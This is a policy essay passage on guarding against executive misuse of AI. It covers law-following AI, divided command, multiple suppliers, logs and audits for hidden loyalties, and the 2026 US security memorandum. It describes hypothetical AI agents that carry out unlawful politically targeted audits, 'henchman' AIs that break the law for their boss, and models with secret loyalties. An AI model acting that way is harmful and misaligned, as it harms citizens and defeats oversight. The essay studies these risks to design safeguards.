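Judicial review alone would have come too late. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court. At that speed, a lawsuit filed on the day of the June order would have restored access only two days sooner than it actually returned. Anthropic would also have had fewer arguments, because the 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rule that lets judges cancel arbitrary agency actions. The company could still have made constitutional claims. Its customers might have had no case at all. *The Once And Future Fable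 #5*, by thezvi, quotes an argument about who besides the laboratories could sue.

A narrower trigger for emergency suspensions would have helped more. Congress could allow them only if a model gives attackers much more help than models they can already use. Under that rule, officials would have had to answer Anthropic's claim that other public models had similar weaknesses. But legislators cannot foresee every danger. A list of dangers written in 2024 would probably have left out AI agents that break into other companies during tests. A general power for unforeseen cases could fill the gap if it lasted only a few days.

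Published criteria would have let Anthropic predict the order, and let outsiders ask whether officials treated its competitors the same way. Vague criteria would do little to help with either. In an essay for Blaze Media (2026), Stephen Pimentel also questions whether good faith is enough. He accepts that the security agencies are serious and capable, but asks how much technical judgement a republic should hand them.

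An independent regulator could have tested Amazon's finding without worrying about what the president wanted. In April, the administration hired and fired a CAISI director within days, according to AP, which shows why job security matters. Congress could give a regulator's leaders fixed terms, though the Supreme Court has increasingly allowed presidents to dismiss such officials. Even a regulator independent of the president may not be independent of industry, since one that hires most of its experts from three companies may judge risk much as those companies do.

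An automatic expiry date would have worked fastest. If an emergency suspension ended after seven days unless a judge extended it, the government would have had to produce its evidence within a week, and Anthropic would have lost 12 fewer days if that evidence was weak. A short deadline avoids some of the problems of sunset clauses that legislatures keep renewing, because a judge has to examine the specific case rather than the general fear of AI. But judges often defer to secret evidence, so they would need their own technical advisers with security clearances.

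Congress could combine these limits in one statute, but President Trump could veto it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majority in the new Senate at 56 to 44, 11 votes short of what is needed there to override a veto. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that includes risk management and independent evaluation duties for companies. A bill that also limited the executive would be less attractive to a president, unless legislators attached it to money or powers that he wanted.

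### Resilience and wide access

Some critics would rather not create most of these powers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make society resilient, meaning better able to resist harm and recover from it. They doubt that restrictions can keep AI from spreading, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. They also argue that restrictions would leave society dependent on a few companies' models, so a flaw in one could affect everybody.

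One proposal is to put defences closer to the point of harm. A model cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email, but an email filter can check the links and the sender's address. The filter also protects people from fraudulent emails written by humans, and it gives nobody authority over who may use a model.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin similarly argues that researchers should speed up technologies that favour defenders and do not need a central authority. His examples include better air filtration, faster vaccines, secure software and tools that let strangers check disputed claims online. He worries about both a catastrophe and a world government strong enough to prevent one, and defensive technology reduces the first danger without adding to the second.

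Wide access also reduces the executive's advantage over courts and newspapers. This matters most where officials are the most likely abusers, and less where the threat is an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

A new pathogen is the hardest case. Even with extraordinarily fast work, regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. If infections with an engineered disease doubled every week, 100 cases would become more than 100,000 in ten weeks. Clean indoor air would slow the spread before anyone had identified the disease, but installing the equipment in millions of buildings would take years. A developer can publish a dangerous model in an afternoon, and nobody can recall the copies.

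Some restrictions can give defenders time to make systems more resilient. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it can fix 30 a day. A 30-day head start lets them fix 900 before attackers get the model. But if only 400 of the flaws are in software that the chosen partners maintain, at least 600 will remain when the model comes out. This is a good argument for the delay in the June order and against its secret partner list, since a small volunteer project may maintain code that thousands of hospitals use.

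For biological weapons, governments could put the strictest controls on physical materials. An attacker who has learned from a model how to make a pathogen still needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and far fewer people order DNA than talk to an AI model. Screening would miss an attacker who owned a DNA synthesis machine, so officials might have to license those machines too. An official who abused this licensing power could obstruct a laboratory, but the power wouldn't give them access to the private conversations of 100 million people.

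## Rules for the government's own AI systems

Governments use AI as well as regulate it, and limits on regulators don't stop a president from misusing the software inside a tax agency. Since 1998, it has been a crime in the United States for the president, White House staff and most cabinet members to ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. If AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) did the work instead, the duty to report might apply to nobody, because an agent is not an employee.

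### An order to investigate opponents

Suppose a president wants the IRS to investigate 500 donors to the opposition. In 1972 President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of supporters of Nixon's election opponent to investigate. Walters locked the list in his safe, did nothing about it, and later gave it to a congressional committee.

Now suppose that AI agents do nearly all of the agency's work and obey the president without question. An aide types the order into a system that only the president's appointees can see. The agents search the donors' returns and bank records, find real mistakes in 300 of the returns, and write a neutral reason for each audit. That afternoon, each of those donors is sent an ordinary audit letter, with no way of knowing about the others. No employee has seen the list, so nobody can lock it in a safe or take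 it to Congress.

A federal prosecution is harder to automate, because a grand jury of citizens normally has to approve serious charges. In September 2025 Erik Siebert, a federal prosecutor in Virginia, left office under pressure after doubting the evidence against two of President Trump's opponents, former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. Trump publicly demanded charges and within days replaced Siebert with one of his former personal lawyers, who obtained indictments of Comey and James within three weeks. But Trump could not replace the judge who dismissed the cases in November because the new prosecutor's appointment was unlawful, or the jurors on the two grand juries that refused to charge James again in December.

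### Law-following AI

A law-following AI obeys the people in charge of it but refuses to break the law for them. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", a loyal AI that breaks the law whenever the benefit to its boss outweighs the risk. A henchman can look law-abiding for a long time, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

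Models can already read laws in ordinary language, so O'Keefe and colleagues do not want engineers to translate statutes into computer code. An agent could look up the applicable law, reason about it, and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. It would have to follow the most important laws, such as constitutional rights and the core of criminal law, but could take some legal risks. It would have legal duties without being a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation.

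The case is strongest in government, where the threat of a later lawsuit restrains AI least. In one example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by secretly stopping his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue the agent, because it is not a person. He also cannot sue the state, which has immunity, or the medical staff, whom the agent deceived.

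O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test agents before giving them sensitive work, and to reject any that score too low. Congress could also make official acts by untested agents void. An audit notice from such an agent, for example, would have no legal force. A judge would only have to refuse to recognise the notice, and wouldn't need the executive to carry out an order.

The test would be hard to get right. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82% of the time, but the models recalled the right rule only 59% of the time. Newer models do better. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-5 scored nearly 20 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark. Even an agent that was right 99% of the time would make 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions. A good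 test would also have to hide illegal aims in routine work, since even the most cautious models in Hall's study readily repaired tools of repression.

### When authorities disagree about the law

The president's lawyers might write that the 1998 law on audits is unconstitutional because it limits his control of the executive branch. In the United States, the attorney general's legal opinions generally bind the rest of that branch. If the AI agents accept the opinion, they obey the law only as the president's appointees read it, but if they reject it, software is overruling the government's chief lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require agents to refuse in such a case.

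An AI agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach conclusions that no judge would accept. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which ties its decisions to a human authority. Designers would have to prevent the agent from treating an act as legal because it could hide the evidence or because the president might pardon everyone involved. Prediction also fails for rules that bind the executive but are unlikely ever to reach a court.

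Relying on courts also carries a risk. If one trial judge's ruling changed how every government AI agent behaved, that judge's mistakes would immediately take effect nationwide. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases.

While a panel deliberates, a civilian agent could usually take the course that is easier to reverse. Delaying an audit for two weeks does little harm, whereas opening one exposes private records. Military systems need a different rule, because an army that does nothing during a coup lets an active minority win. These systems could keep defending the country against foreign attack, refuse new domestic orders, and block any unit that moves against the legislature or the courts. But someone would have to decide which unit was the attacker,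 and plotters would have good reason to capture or imitate that person.

### Divided command and several suppliers

Forethought suggests two ways to stop one person from commanding too much of an automated army. Different groups of weapons could take orders from different officers, so a president would need many officers to cooperate. Or a large group of weapons could act only if several officials approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might also have a veto.

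Requiring more officials to approve an order makes a coup harder, but it also makes it harder to respond to an attack. Suppose five officials can approve an order, and each is independently 20% likely to join a plot and 95% likely to be reachable in an emergency.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough officials join a plot | Chance that too few are reachable for a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 67% | Almost zero |
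| Three of five | 6% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 23% |

Requiring three approvals gives most of the protection with very little loss of readiness. The figures are illustrative and assume that the officials decide independently. If the president can dismiss all five officials, he can keep replacing them until three agree, so at least some of them should owe their jobs to someone else.

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if one company's systems have a secret loyalty. If five companies each supply a fifth of an army's machines, one compromised company gives plotters 20% of the force. That might still be enough for a coup if the other machines did nothing, so those machines must be able to resist a coup as well as refuse to join it. Forethought adds that the companies must rely on different AI developers. Five robot makers that all use one laboratory's model could fail together.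 Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch that people control and that works even if the AI misbehaves.

### Partisan use, logs and audits

A ban on partisan use would forbid officials to use government AI to help their party or harm its opponents. The Hatch Act of 1939, which restricts federal employees' political activity, shows how such a ban can fail. When a senior presidential appointee breaks the act, the president decides on the punishment. In 2019 the office that enforces the act recommended that Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for violating it, and he refused.

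Enforcing a ban also requires evidence. The government's systems could record each instruction, who gave it and what the agents did, and immediately send a copy to an inspector outside the president's control. Responsibility is harder to trace when agents create other agents and pass work to them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that investigators can do so only if every agent is registered as soon as it is created. The logs would contain private tax records, so the inspector would also have to work under strict limits.

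Logs of what people ordered can't reveal whether a model has a secret loyalty. Forethought wants independent auditors to look for one by examining the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code and the history of changes to it. Developers would also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store copies in several safe places, so that inspectors could confirm that a ministry was running the model the auditors had examined. The fingerprint would not reveal changes to the written instructions officials give the model, so inspectors would have to check those instructions separately.

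Some abuses would still go unrecorded. For example, if an engineer's boss told her to switch off the logging, she might be the only witness. She would need a confidential way to reach someone outside the agency, and legal protection from dismissal. Forethought also suggests that AI systems alert independent bodies when somebody asks for help with a coup. A false alarm could expose a legitimate secret operation, so the alerts should go to inspectors with security clearances, who would check them before anyone acted.

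### The same order with safeguards

The president's order to investigate 500 donors would now have to pass several points at which somebody or something could stop it.

| Stage | Safeguard | What could stop the order | How the president might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aide enters the names | Logs go to an outside inspector | The inspector sees the list and tells Congress | Use a system that keeps no logs |
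| Agents read the order | The agents follow the law | They refuse because of the 1998 law | Replace the names with criteria that fit the donors |
| Agents choose the returns | Another supplier's model checks the choice | It finds that nearly everyone on the list is a donor | Spread the audits over a year |
| The audits need approval | An official with job security decides | She refuses or reports the order | Replace her |
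| Donors go to court | Judges can see the logs | A judge cancels the audits | Claim that the logs are secret |

If each stage independently had a 50% chance of stopping the order, the order would get through about 3% of the time. But if the president controlled the inspector, the approving official and the agents' instructions, only the other supplier's model and the courts could still stop it, and it would get through 25% of the time.

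An official who ordered audits of opposition donors could hide them by spreading them among the year's other audits. If 3% of taxpayers are opposition donors, a fair batch of 500 audits should include about 15 of them, so a batch made up entirely of donors would be obvious. But the IRS carries out roughly half a million audits a year, and an extra 500 donors would raise their share only from 3% to about 3.1%. Donors also tend to be richer than other taxpayers, which could explain a much larger difference. Checking for a difference would also require matching tax records to political donations, which would create the list an abuser would want. A record of the original order is therefore much better evidence than statistics about who was audited.

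### How a leader could remove the safeguards

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures, but still expects them to help. Some would-be autocrats would act only if taking power were easy. Removing a safeguard can also alert opponents and make enemies of the people that safeguard benefits.

| Safeguard | Who enforces it | How a president could remove it | What removal would cost |
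|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Testers, then courts | Waive the test or install an untested model | Courts could treat its acts as void, if a statute says so |
| Divided command | The officials who approve orders | Dismiss them and appoint loyalists | Delay, resignations and public alarm |
| Several suppliers | Purchasing officials | Cancel the other contracts | Dependence on one company |
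| Ban on partisan use | An inspector or prosecutor | Dismiss the enforcer | A scandal, if anyone finds out |
| Outside logs | The inspector who receives them | Stop sending them | A gap that the inspector would notice |
| Audits for secret loyalty | Independent auditors | Deny them access | The risk that the AI is loyal to someone else |
| Limits in contracts | The supplier | Change supplier | Delay and perhaps a worse model |
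| Whistleblower protection | A separate office and the courts | Dismiss the head of the office | Little, unless courts or Congress object |
| Experts for Congress and the courts | Congress and the judges | Refuse to give them information | Subpoenas and fights over funding |

Any of these safeguards depends on the president's goodwill if it rests only on a presidential order, since he can replace that order with another. The ban on partisan use and the protection of whistleblowers also depend on his goodwill if he can dismiss the people who enforce them, even if Congress wrote the rules. Limits in contracts depend partly on his need for a particular supplier. Experts who work for Congress and a statute under which courts refuse to recognise an untested AI agent's acts depend least on his goodwill.

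### How older checks held up in 2025 and 2026

An inspector general who receives AI logs would need much stronger protection from dismissal, or would have to work for Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, although the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons. That September a federal judge held that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

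Civil servants also lost protection. In February 2025 Trump fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against whistleblowers. He also fired a member of the board that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, and the board had too few members to decide cases for about half the year. In February 2026 the administration completed a rule that could remove job protection from an estimated 50,000 employees in posts that influence policy. Supporters of the rule want to stop officials from obstructing lawful policy. Some officials still resisted, including the IRS risk officer whose statement helped expose the unlawful sharing of tax records.

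Divided control of the armed forces was a more effective check on the president. American governors normally command their states' National Guard troops, but the president can take control of them in some circumstances. Trump did so in California in June 2025, over Governor Newsom's objections, and sent troops to Los Angeles, and Newsom sued. In December the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the Guard in Illinois while a similar case continued, and he then announced that he was withdrawing troops from Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland. The governors had their own lawyers, voters and legal claim to the troops, and a president could not take these away by firing someone.

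Checks inside the military were weaker. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the country's highest-ranking officer, and Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to a president's orders. That November Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democratic legislators reminded soldiers in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. Hegseth censured Kelly and tried to reduce his retirement rank, but a judge blocked the punishment in February 2026.

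Historically, checks on the executive seem to have lasted longer when their enforcers had authority that did not come from the executive. This is a reason to give the logs to Congress and the keys to officials whom the president did not appoint. History offers weaker evidence about safeguards built into software, because no government has tried them at this scale.

### What the United States has adopted

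The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, includes several of the new designs. It requires AI for national security to be controllable and to operate "in accordance with applicable laws, government policies, and guidance". It directs agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers and keeps commanders responsible for how their people use AI. It also bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

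These rules are weaker than they look. The memorandum does not explain what a system should do if a government policy conflicts with a law, and it does not explicitly ban investigating political opponents. Agencies can grant exceptions to its contracting rules for up to a year. They must report these exceptions to two of the president's assistants, but not to Congress. Nobody can enforce the memorandum in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

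The memorandum also shows how easily one president can undo another's rules. With only a signature, Trump replaced a directive from President Biden and its associated guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as revoking some of Biden's restrictions.

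The memorandum's rules on contracts go against Forethought's view that supply contracts are a promising safeguard because a government cannot change their terms alone. Agencies must now make sure that no company can disable a system the military depends on or change it without approval, and must end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, interprets the second requirement as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text does not go quite that far, but after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, a cautious supplier would probably read it the same way.

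Congress has moved towards the simpler safeguard of keeping people in the chain of command. Senator Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would ensure humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in summer 2026 (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to use the same bill to make the Pentagon uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations. The two chambers were still negotiating the final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

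A rule about lethal force would keep a person who could refuse to fire, provided that person had time to think and did more than click a button. It would not cover the tax agency's use of AI or stop an AI system from choosing whom the police should watch.

### Expertise for legislatures and courts

Someone outside the executive branch has to understand the logs and audits. Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s and studied subjects from nuclear war to computer security. Congress closed it in 1995 to save money. A president cannot abolish such an office alone, but the 1995 closure shows that legislators may neglect one.

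The incoming Democratic majorities have promised investigations of surveillance and government technology. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the committee to protect their own authority. It would have limited use without engineers who could examine AI models. Forethought wants information about powerful systems to reach legislators from all major parties, so that the president's allies could not keep it to themselves.

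American judges can already appoint their own experts, though they seldom do. In the case of the 500 donors, a court-appointed expert could check whether the agency had altered the logs and whether the model matched its fingerprint. Without one, the judge would have to decide whether to believe the government's engineers or the donors', and only the government's would have had full access to the system.

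### Objections to the safeguards

One objection to training government AI systems to refuse a president's orders is that voters elected the president, not the engineers who train the systems. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that human agents have never owed anyone obedience to unlawful orders. Soldiers must refuse some of them, and civil servants have a right to refuse, though its extent is unclear. Law is also a more legitimate limit than a developer's own values, because elected legislators write it and courts can settle disputes about it. A refusal would not transfer the president's power to the AI system, since the president could still ask a court to approve the order or ask the legislature to change the law.

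That reply is weaker where the law is vague. Participants at the 2025 workshop pointed out that designers would have to choose whether an AI interprets a statute by its wording or its purpose. If that choice were copied across a government, it could affect more cases than any single judge decides, so it should not be left to a supplier. They also discussed how people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws.

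In an autocracy, law-following AI could make repression worse. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might prevent acts of resistance or report dissidents because the law required it. An AI that faithfully followed Xinjiang's laws would not ignore violations, as a human police officer there sometimes can. Law-following AI therefore protects people only where the law already does.

If companies alone decided what their models refuse, they would gain a veto over government. This was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, and a statute could address most of it. Congress would set the limits, a public body would test whether models follow them, and suppliers could not add their own limits or switch the system off during a war. The memorandum's ban on commercial off-switches would be reasonable under such a law. Without that law, the ban removes a private limit on the executive without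 replacing it with an enforceable public one.

Safeguards could also slow a country's defence. Three officials may have no time to confer before shooting down an incoming missile, but they usually do before sending armed robots into the capital, so the rules for the two cases can differ. Forethought tentatively suggests forbidding fully autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to deal with any human insurrection. The ban would do little to limit the military in a foreign war.

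Testing is harder to combine with rapid adoption. O'Keefe and colleagues call the risk of slowing governments' adoption of AI perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal, and they have not yet designed a test that would avoid such delays. A rival that skipped testing could automate its forces sooner, but its commanders would know less about whether those forces had hidden flaws or obeyed someone else.
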